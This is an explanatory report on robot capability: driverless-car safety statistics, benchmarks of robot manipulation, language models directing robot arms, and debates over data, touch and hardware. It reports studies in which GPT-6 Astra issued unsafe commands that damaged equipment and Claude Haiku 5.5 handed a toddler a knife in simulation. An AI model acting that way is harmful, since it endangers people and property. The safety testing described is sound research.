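Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how many miles would be enough. They used the compounding formula in reverse. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than F, we need a distance that a car with that rate would complete without a death only 5% of the time:

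$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur. Reliably detecting that driverless cars are 20% safer than people would take 11 billion miles.

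Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first threshold in distance, but people died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a queue of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo accepts that it can't yet draw a statistical conclusion about fatalities.

Showing that driverless cars are safer may not take billions of miles, because a large advantage is much easier to prove than a small one. If the cars were involved in 80% fewer deaths per mile than the national average, they would have a nearly 90% chance of covering 578 million miles with two deaths or fewer. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and at that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027. However, the national average includes rural roads and motorways, so a fair test would need a benchmark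 for city streets.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a test fleet of 100 cars, running day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet can now drive that far in about 16 months, but only because its cars are already carrying passengers. Their main conclusion, that test drives can't prove this kind of safety before a service opens, therefore still holds. The software also changes during those miles, so the total covers a series of versions rather than the current one alone.

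Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

### Why robots moved around before they handled things

Robots that mainly move around already work in many places outside road traffic, while most robots that handle objects are still in laboratories. Rivière and Denain list wheeled robots that deliver meals in Japan, carriers in hospitals, thousands of driverless trucks in mines and a $45,000 submarine that inspects pipes at depths of up to 300 metres. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, where radio delays prevented anyone on Earth from steering it.

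Rivière and Denain give three reasons why moving around is easier for robots than handling objects. A robot crossing a room can usually be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but the same error would make it miss a glass or knock it over. A moving robot also has few contact forces to manage, since it mostly avoids touching things. Finally, contact is hard to simulate accurately, so skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably for moving than for grasping.

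Doors and lifts are a small test of this explanation, because they require a robot to touch something mid-journey. The robots that have operated lifts themselves took at least five times as long as a person. Airport wheelchairs in Tokyo avoid the problem by communicating with the lift electronically.

Navigation was automated before manipulation, which fits poorly with the evolutionary view that older skills are harder to automate. Animals could navigate long before any of them had hands, so navigation should have been the harder skill to automate. Differences in how much error each task tolerates explain this order better than the age of the skills.

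Battery life limits navigation to about two hours for the best four-legged robots and most long-endurance drones. Delivery robots work only in small zones and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road.

### Weak capability or a strict standard?

Driving needs much of the same skill as these jobs, yet it has taken far longer to automate than its early promoters expected, and METR found that Tesla's self-driving was improving much more slowly than AI in other domains. Part of the explanation is that driving has to be far more reliable than any other domain in METR's comparison. METR's time horizons use a 50% success rate, which is good enough for a programmer who can check the code and try again. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles an hour, human drivers in Waymo's cities are involved in an injury crash about once every 10,600 hours, and Waymo's cars about once every 60,000.

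How safe driverless cars must be before they are allowed on the road is partly a political choice. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes research by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who found that allowing the cars once they are just better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

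But a strict standard can't explain everything. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and six years later its cars still needed trained operators because the software wasn't good enough to go without them. Injury figures suggest that average safety on familiar streets has since stopped being the main obstacle. Waymo's cars still can't handle as wide a range of places as human drivers can. A person who learns to drive in Phoenix can drive a rental car in a snowy town they have never seen, but no driverless car on the market can adapt like that. This is a weakness of capability, although caution, regulation and the cost of cars and depots have probably slowed the expansion as well.

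Delivery robots and mining trucks help to separate two things that make city driving hard, the unpredictable surroundings and the harm a vehicle can do. A delivery robot shares the pavement with the public and sometimes gets stuck, but it is light and travels at about 7 kilometres an hour, so companies can use it while it is still unreliable. A mining truck could easily kill someone, but it works on a closed site with few surprises.

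## How fast robot manipulation is improving

Robots have long been worse at manipulation (handling objects) than at moving around. Progress in manipulation sped up sharply in 2026, partly because general language models began to direct robot arms well. No single benchmark measures how much it sped up, because researchers replace their tests as robots master them, and few systems from 2022 have attempted a test from 2026.

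### Linking four benchmarks

Yang and colleagues worked around this problem by putting 44 robot-control systems, and the tasks they attempted, on one Elo scale. The systems date from December 2022 to October 2026. The data cover 395,092 trials on four simulated benchmarks: LIBERO and SimplerEnv, which use one robot arm, and the newer RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo, which use two.

Systems that attempted more than one benchmark let us place those benchmarks on the same scale, as on Epoch AI's index. Suppose system A completes a task from an old benchmark 91% of the time and a task from a new one 9% of the time. A is then 400 points above the old task and 400 points below the new one, so the new task is 800 points harder. If system B completes the new task half the time, B is 400 points better than A. We can expect B to complete the old task 99% of the time, even if B has never attempted it.

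Of the 44 systems, 25 provide such links. But developers usually train a separate version of a system for each benchmark, and this tuning helps some systems much more than others. The formula therefore includes a term for it:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(\mu + \gamma - \beta)/400}$$

Here p is the expected score, μ is the system's general capability and β is the difficulty of the task. The extra term, γ, is how much better or worse the system does on that benchmark than expected from its general capability. For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97% of trials on LIBERO but almost never on RoboDojo, and its level is 657 points higher on LIBERO.

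To test the scale, Yang and colleagues hid all of a system's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its results on the others. Over 61 such cases, the predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, while a simple guess that the system would match the average of the others was off by 11.9 points. The links are weakest between one-arm and two-arm benchmarks. Predicting RoboTwin scores from LIBERO alone was less accurate than the simple guess.

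### The jump since June 2026

A line fitted to the scores of all 44 systems rises by about 171 points a year, so the odds of success doubled every 8.5 months. If the average system succeeds at a task half the time, the average system a year later should succeed about 73% of the time.

The record score rose much more suddenly. It rose by 243 points between Google's RT-1 in December 2022 and a system called G0.5 in June 2026, or about 70 points a year. It then rose by 257 points in just over four months, reaching 2,078 with WALL-OSS-1.0-lite in October. That is about 730 points a year, ten times the earlier pace.

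The speed-up is probably real, but its size is less certain. Three of the four record-holders before June 2026 had attempted only one-arm benchmarks, while all eight since then had attempted two-arm ones, so the comparison depends on the links between one-arm and two-arm benchmarks, which are the weakest in the scale. WALL-OSS-1.0-lite has results only on RoboDojo, and with a single benchmark, nobody can tell how much of a system's success comes from tuning for it. Under this method, most of that success counts as general capability.

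But the raw scores, which don't depend on the scale, also rose. On the version of RoboTwin 2.0 that randomises the scene, the best score stayed at 46% for more than a year and then climbed to 76% between August and October 2026. Developers could have tuned for that benchmark all along, so tuning alone would not easily explain the sudden rise. On RoboDojo, the best score doubled from 21% to 42% within four months of the benchmark's release.

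Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an even faster rise on a separate index. The best system's odds of beating an older one grew more than ninefold in the three months to late November, according to the report, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. Yang and colleagues' record rose by 207 points over their last three months, which raises the equivalent odds only about 3.3-fold. The difference may come largely from two new language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Playground credits for the acceleration and which Yang and colleagues did not rate. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some interest in reporting a dramatic result.

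### When RoboDojo might saturate

RoboDojo, from July 2026, is the hardest of the four benchmarks. Its 42 tasks include pouring balls into a vase, playing noughts and crosses, and putting away a laptop and headphones. The tasks fall into five groups, which test generalisation, precision, long sequences of steps, memory and open-ended instructions.

Yang and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best system's expected success rate is at least 50% on 90% of the tasks. By this definition, LIBERO, SimplerEnv and RoboTwin 2.0 are all saturated. On RoboDojo, the share of tasks that meet this 50% threshold rose from 11% in July to 44% in October.

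A system would need a rating of about 2,758 to saturate the benchmark, 680 points above WALL-OSS-1.0-lite's. If the top rating keeps rising by 730 points a year, the best system would get there in about 11 months, around September 2027. The 95% interval runs from April 2027 to January 2028.

That interval assumes the recent pace will last, and the evidence for that pace is eight records set within about four months. The best level on RoboTwin 2.0's randomised tasks rose by only about 200 points a year over the first 16 months. If RoboDojo progressed as slowly, it would not saturate until 2029. However, RoboDojo's own records have risen slightly faster than the general scale, and continuing their trend would bring saturation in June 2027.

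### Three kinds of controller

Of the three types of robot-control system on the scale, vision-language-action models are the most common. These models, which include WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. World-action models also predict how the scene will change. When reaching for a cup, for example, a world-action model predicts both the movements that will close the gripper and what the cameras should see as it closes. Six of the eight highest-rated systems are world-action models from September and October 2026.

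LLM agents are general language models that direct a robot through a fixed software interface, without robot training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, ranks sixth of the 44 on this basis. GPT-5.5, released five months earlier, ranks 39th with the same interface.

The rating for GPT-6 Astra comes from an experiment in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At each turn, the model received images from three cameras and the positions of the two grippers, and replied with a target position for a gripper. Ordinary geometric software calculated how to bend the joints, and the simulator moved the arm. The model then received new images and the gripper's remaining distance from its target. It had up to 100 turns per attempt and received no depth measurements.

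GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts. The best of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard at the time scored 19.3%. Two other language models scored much lower, with 0.9% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for DeepSeek-Flash, a Chinese model. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because Zhang and colleagues gave them a description of each task and its scoring that the trained policies did not have.

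GPT-6 Astra was also good at very different tasks from the trained policies:

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Aligning blocks | 50% | 0% |
| Solving an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 79% |
| Inserting tubes in a rack | 0% | 59% |
| Matching an opponent's mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues describe an attempt at the mahjong task in which the model chose the correct tile, but the model never completed the task in 50 attempts. While building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one.

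Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across the three language models they rated. The models scored 12 points higher than the scale predicts on open-ended tasks and 4 points higher on memory, but 7 points lower on precision and 9 points lower on long sequences. Three models on one benchmark are too few to establish a general rule, and the weakness in precision may already be shrinking. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but the leading system's odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months.

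Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, seems to be far ahead of the systems on the scale, but Yang and colleagues could not rate it because no scores for individual tasks were available. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 64.9% on simulated RoboDojo, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, almost a fivefold increase in the odds. Anthropic ran the test itself at the model's highest effort setting.

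Fable 5.2's 64.9% probably includes partial credit, because Anthropic's figure for GPT-6 Astra, 29.8%, is close to the 29.0 that Zhang and colleagues got with partial credit and well above their 22.5% for complete success. Fable 5.2 may therefore complete considerably fewer than 65% of the tasks. Its lead over WALL-OSS-1.0-lite is still large, however, because that model's 42% also includes partial credit. If the lead holds up in outside tests, saturation may come earlier than September 2027.

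### Language models on real arms

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general models by having them direct a real two-armed robot, because real arms, unlike simulated ones, can sag, overheat and drift out of calibration. Each version of a model got 20 attempts at each of six RoboDojo tasks, such as stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. It could use at most 40 actions per attempt and earned partial credit for each stage it reached. For example, loading one of three objects into the safe scored 25%.

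The strongest models averaged 45% to 48%, with Gemini 4 Argon first at 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. These averages mostly reflect partly finished tasks. Models usually identified the right next step and could recover from a failed move, but they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as bumping the safe shut or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

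The models that did better at stacking bowls were the ones that checked their grip. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave almost the same reading when it held a bowl as when it was empty. Five models checked by trying to lift the bowl, and each completed the task at least 70% of the time. The other four often let go of a bowl they were already holding, and none completed the task more than 25% of the time. No model did well at standing up bottles, which were near the limit of the arms' reach. In 180 attempts, models stood up one bottle six times and never stood up two.

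GPT-6 Astra graded every attempt from video, including its own, so grading errors could favour some models. Such errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 25% and 70%.

### Why the percentage cannot keep doubling

Leet and colleagues fitted a curve to the record scores from July to October 2026 and found that the record doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval from 36.1 to 59.5 days. The curve is a fair description of those four months, but the trend can't continue because scores can't exceed 100%. The last record was 48.4%, and the curve passes 100% about eight weeks after it.

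Odds show how much harder each doubling becomes:

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 24% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 2.3-fold |
| 24% to 48% | 0.32 | 0.92 | 2.9-fold |
| 48% to 96% | 0.92 | 24 | 26-fold |

The score will therefore level off near 100% even if the odds keep growing steadily. METR's time horizons don't have this ceiling, because researchers can always write a longer task. Yang and colleagues' ratings have no ceiling either, although a benchmark stops being informative about a system that succeeds at nearly everything.

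Leet and colleagues also measured speed, which, unlike a percentage score, isn't capped at 100%. The fastest model in July completed 12.4 task stages per hour, and the fastest in September completed 54.4. But the September figure is for GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's ultrafast service, which cost $4.51 per stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 per stage and took about four times as long. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the best score, was the slowest. It sometimes left an arm outstretched for so long while reasoning that the arm overheated.

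### Damage, delay and cost

Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms, but stopped early because the model kept issuing unsafe commands. Some of these damaged the equipment, though no one was hurt. Leet and colleagues reduced this risk with software that limited how far an arm could move in one action.

The same model did much better with more time and better tools. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave it up to two hours per attempt and a camera that measures depth, and let it write and run programs as it worked. It succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight kinds of task.

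| Task | Successes | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 minutes | $11.69 |
| Turning six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 minutes | $21.07 |
| Throwing an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 minutes | $8.24 |
| Folding a towel, one fold at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 minutes | $24.14 |
| Folding a towel from both ends at once | 3 of 5 | 21 minutes | $7.46 |

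The times and costs are for successful attempts, and the costs cover only the use of the model. At 51 minutes and $24 a towel, the system is too slow and expensive for laundry. More of the delay came from planning and reasoning than from moving the arms. In one 49-minute assembly task, planning and reasoning took up 68% of the time, and the robot was moving for less than a quarter of it. A version that let the model send several actions at once and reuse its measurements cut the average time for that task from 37 minutes to under 8, and the cost from $16.62 to $3.82.

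Delay is a more serious problem for a robot that can fall over. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Claude plays robotics* that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models they tested could issue only one every few seconds. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model generated its next command, and even then no model could get a humanoid robot to stand up.

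One solution is to have the language model write a program beforehand, so that the model isn't used during the task. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that these programs succeeded in 92% of trials across eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. Another solution is to divide the work between a language model and a trained robot policy. In *Next-Manip* (2026), a small classifier gives control to the policy for quick, fine movements and to the language model when reasoning or correction is needed.

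### How much carries over from general training

If a single general capability improves performance in every domain, the best general models should also be the best at directing robots. The RoboDojo scores Anthropic published for four models fit this prediction. Fable 5.2 came first, followed by Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and they rank in the same order on a coding test, a test of business software and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. However, newer models tend to do better on everything, and the rankings of four models could easily match by chance.

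Other results fit this pattern less well. In a parts-assembly test by Jia and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all five attempts and Fable 5.1 in only three, though with so few attempts the difference could be luck. The rise from 0.9% for GPT-5.5 to 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra is harder to attribute to luck. It came in five months with the same interface, and it looks more like the newer model gained a particular skill than like a gradual rise in general ability.

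That skill could have come from general training, such as better practice at judging positions in images, or from training on robot tasks. Zhang and colleagues did not train GPT-6 Astra to control robots, but they could not know everything OpenAI had trained it on. Simulated manipulation suits reinforcement learning because success can be checked and the task restarts instantly, and developers now advertise their robot scores. Training on robot tasks can also have a large effect. After Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, a small Chinese model, on 5,658 successful simulated attempts by GPT-6 Astra, Qwen3.6's success rate on tasks outside that training rose from 0.8% to 57.5% on one benchmark and from 8.3% to 62.3% on another.

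Understanding a task seems to carry over better than knowing exactly where things are. When Zhang and colleagues secretly made the robot's arm move in the opposite direction to its commands, GPT-6 Astra still picked up the object in four of eight attempts. In one of them, it noted that it had the directions backwards. But showing it a single demonstration with the objects in different places lowered its success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, perhaps because it copied positions that no longer applied.

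Berman and colleagues found more direct evidence that locating objects is the problem. Earlier models that chose every movement of a simulated arm completed between 0% and 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. On a subset of ten tasks, the researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could place on the camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. The model's success rate rose from 6% to 32%.

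When the language models instead supervised a trained robot policy, they did far better than they had alone but worse than the policy alone, because they overrode it when it was right. The strongest models helped mainly on three new tasks that the policy could never complete by itself, where their general knowledge made up for gaps in its training.

A model that shows good judgement in text can also fail to apply it when it misreads its surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but much less well when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate how often it would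 happen in a home.

Most of the evidence for the acceleration comes from simulation, where results can be a poor predictor of success on a real arm. Jia and colleagues used an existing method, which practises in simulation and then makes corrections on the real robot, to prepare programs for three tasks. The finished program for building a pyramid succeeded in all 25 simulated trials but in only 1 of 10 real ones. GPT-6 Astra, which could look at the scene and change its plan as it went, succeeded in all 10 real trials. Yang and colleagues plan to add real-robot benchmarks to their scale, which would show whether systems that have gained hundreds of points in simulation since June have gained as much on physical arms.

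## What holds robots back

Roboticists agree that robots handle objects much worse than people do, but disagree about why. Some blame a shortage of training data, while others blame the lack of a sense of touch or most robots' crude hands. Several of these explanations could be right at once. One way to weigh them is to ask whether each limitation is binding, meaning that fixing it alone would make robots noticeably more useful.

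### A gap of 100,000 years

Robots have far less training data than large vision-language models. Roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train one of these models. The largest dataset then collected through teleoperation, in which people steer robots remotely, covered about one year.

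Robots need video matched with the motor commands that produced each movement, and Goldberg considers several ways to get it. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is slow because an hour of work yields an hour of data. Simulation works well for walking and flying but not for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it.

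Goldberg prefers the fourth source, robots that already do paid work. Engineers use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell for one job, such as sorting parcels, and the robot records data as it works. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data this way in four years.

The forecast for closing the gap depends much more on how fast data collection grows than on the size of the gap today. In November 2025, three months after Goldberg's editorial, the robotics company Generalist announced a dataset of 270,000 hours, or about 31 years. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of data every year. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

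The size of the gap also depends on the units. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. That is close to the total amount of good public text, so text alone could account for Goldberg's figure. Goldberg described the figure in terms of text alone in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), although the editorial also counts images.

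However, an hour of reading and an hour of robot movement aren't equivalent. The reader takes in 15,000 words, while a robot that receives 100 commands a second carries out 360,000. Measured in hours, Generalist's dataset was about 3,200 times smaller than the text. If each command counted as a word, it would be only about 135 times smaller. Counting commands overstates the amount of robot data, because each command is usually almost identical to the next, but there is no obviously correct unit. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs, so 100,000 years is better read as a sign that the gap is large than as a target.

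### Data or engineering

Goldberg also moderated a debate in May 2025 on whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises them.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for using data. Rus said that physical equations work well in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that nobody can derive a job like folding laundry from first principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples. With more demonstrations, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, which programmers previously had to plan for by hand.

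Leslie Kaelbling, also of MIT, replied that data can reveal patterns but models provide understanding, and that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard pointed out that real-world robot data are scarce and the variety of tasks is endless, so the success of data in vision and language may not carry over to robotics. Frank Park argued that known principles of motion and force can help engineers choose which data to collect. Animesh Garg wanted to combine the approaches, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

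Much of this disagreement is about timing. Goldberg accepts Sutton's bitter lesson and expects data-driven methods to win eventually, but thinks engineering is the quickest way to get robots working and collecting data. Tedrake expects to need both approaches. Many systems already combine them; GPT-6 Astra, for example, used ordinary geometric software for the joint angles.

Kaelbling's point about safety is harder to settle with more data. A thousand successful trials show how a learned controller behaved in those thousand situations. A good physical model can sometimes show that an arm will never push harder than a certain force, even in situations nobody has tried.

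### What more data has bought

To show that a lack of data is holding robots back, a developer would have to add data, change nothing else, and see robots succeed more often. Generalist has come closest to doing this at scale, though all of its results are self-reported.

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model that the company first trained on different amounts of its general data and then trained further on particular jobs. The error in predicting the next movement followed a power law, as it does for language and driving models:

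$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here L is the error, D is the amount of general data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results.

Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 7 billion kept getting better. A developer using too small a model could easily conclude that more data doesn't help.

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot. The academic study *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that prediction error often failed to track performance on real tasks. A model might predict hundreds of routine movements well and still close the gripper a moment too early. But Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and models with more general training succeeded more often. These results are better evidence than the power law that a lack of data was holding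 robots back.

GEN-1, from April 2026, used half a million hours of data, or about 57 years. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version that had no general training:

| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns of results show how much general training helped. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist also improved its algorithms and let the model practise, so the extra data can explain only part of the improvement. The company says some other tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

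GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data for each task. Its general training used no robot data. The data came from people who wore inexpensive recording devices during everyday activities, a source that isn't among Goldberg's four. Each hour of data still takes an hour to record, but nobody has to buy or steer a robot.

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a newer model could attempt a task after seeing a single demonstration, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Ten small training steps on five minutes of demonstrations raised the average to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, but the single-demonstration result is still surprising because one demonstration had made GPT-6 Astra worse at directing a simulated arm.

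The model could also do things its demonstrations didn't show. After training on people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it used a banana as a brush. Given a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. If results like these hold up outside the company, the shortage of data for each new task may ease much sooner than the 100,000-year figure suggests.

### Does dexterity need touch?

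In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that many companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, partly because engineers already knew how to record them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch, and videos of hands don't capture it.

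A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With numbed fingertips, the same person fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

The person did light the match, though. Touch at the fingertips made the job faster and more reliable, but it wasn't strictly necessary, at least for someone who could still feel the rest of the hand and had a lifetime of practice. (Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.)

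Robots have since managed more without touch than some experts expected. In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, set household challenges for humanoid robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months using only cameras. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said that turning a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require force sensing. But a wrist camera shows the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can estimate the force from that. The robots were still unreliable, with an average success rate of about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain.

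Controlled experiments show where touch helps. Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, trained versions of the same system with and without touch sensors and a wrist camera. Every version also had two cameras further from the hand. The table gives the success rate over 60 attempts:

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
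| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Putting a plug in a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch added 17 to 22 points on these tasks even when the robot also had a wrist camera, but it made little or no difference to placing a rigid block in a box. Adding the camera to touch sometimes seemed to make performance worse. The researchers can't explain why, and chance is one possibility.

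*τ* (2026) found a similar gap between picking objects up and using them. Without its touch module, the system still grasped the objects every time, but its success at complete tasks fell from 71% to 29%. Software matters as well as the sensor. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), adding touch raised average success from 59% to 69%, and a better way of combining touch with vision raised it to 80%.

Robots may need touch more in training than in use. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-only system trained to imitate one with touch sensors. Across four real tasks, the imitator succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 50% for a camera-only system trained the ordinary way and 76% for the system with live touch. Live touch added only three successes in 80 attempts over the imitator. A company could therefore put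 touch sensors on a few robots in its laboratory and sell thousands without them. Even with live touch, the robot plugged in a USB stick in only 25% of attempts.

So a lack of touch sensing holds robots back on some tasks when training data are limited. The Toyota Research Institute's policies in the table learned from only about 200 demonstrations per task. After visiting Physical Intelligence, Holson had the impression that more video demonstrations can make up for missing force sensors. To test this, somebody would have to keep adding demonstrations and see whether the advantage of touch disappears.

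### Better hands

Most robot hands are still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks reports that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. In another post, he suggests that useful hands need progress in five areas at once, including cheap mechanisms, hard-wearing skin and sensors that last. A laboratory that improves only one of these has trouble persuading others to adopt the improvement.

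Researchers can directly test whether hardware is the limiting factor by having a skilled person control the robot. If the operator can do the job through the same cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough and the software is at fault.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Physical Intelligence's general robot model, compares the model with ten very experienced human operators at folding shirts. The operators used a large two-armed robot that they had never used for the job, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model, which had no laundry data from that robot, succeeded 80% of the time. Simple grippers are therefore adequate for folding shirts. Better hands might not raise the success rate much, and the operators would probably have improved with practice on the hands they had. Lighting a match with the same grippers would be a much harder test of the hardware.

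### What has left the laboratory

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated how close robots were to doing 11 industrial and household tasks without human control.

| Stage | Industrial | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking and placing varied items | None |
| Working in the laboratory | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects | Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
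| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture | Cooking simple meals |

Commercial robots work in places people have arranged for them. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles books, bottles and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area closed to people, and calls for help when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99% of the time.

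Robots were also folding some laundry for customers. DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the required standard. But towels are nearly identical, and no robot was folding the full range of household clothes commercially.

Robots have improved at several of these tasks since February. For example, no robot had shown by then that it could take a rubbish bag out of an indoor bin, and π0.7 can now replace the bag in a bin. GEN-1's results came in April, when Generalist also began giving early customers access. But the robots' makers ran these tests, and a robot that passes them may still fail in a customer's warehouse.

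Reliability is the limiting factor when a robot can do a job but fails too often for anyone to use it. The acceptable failure rate depends on the possible harm, as it does for vehicles. A 1% failure rate left DYNA with about 22 substandard towels a day, which somebody could easily refold. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, and staff pick it up. A home robot that handled 300 objects a day with 99% reliability would make three mistakes daily. That would hardly matter with socks, but few people would accept it with wine glasses or pans of hot oil.

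Although robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. The longer hours only partly compensate. A robot four times slower than a person, like the humanoid parcel sorter they describe, does five hours' worth of human work in 20 hours, which is less than an eight-hour shift. A warehouse would therefore need more than one robot to replace each worker, and speed would hold robots back if that made them too expensive. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can take all afternoon to do a load of laundry while the owner is out.

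Speed also seems to be improving quickly. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier systems.

### Unfamiliar places and tasks

Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, which means succeeding with objects, places and tasks that were absent from training. A factory can keep everything in the same position, but people at home buy new pans and move the furniture. Most demonstrations show a robot in the setting it was trained for, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well it would work in a different kitchen.

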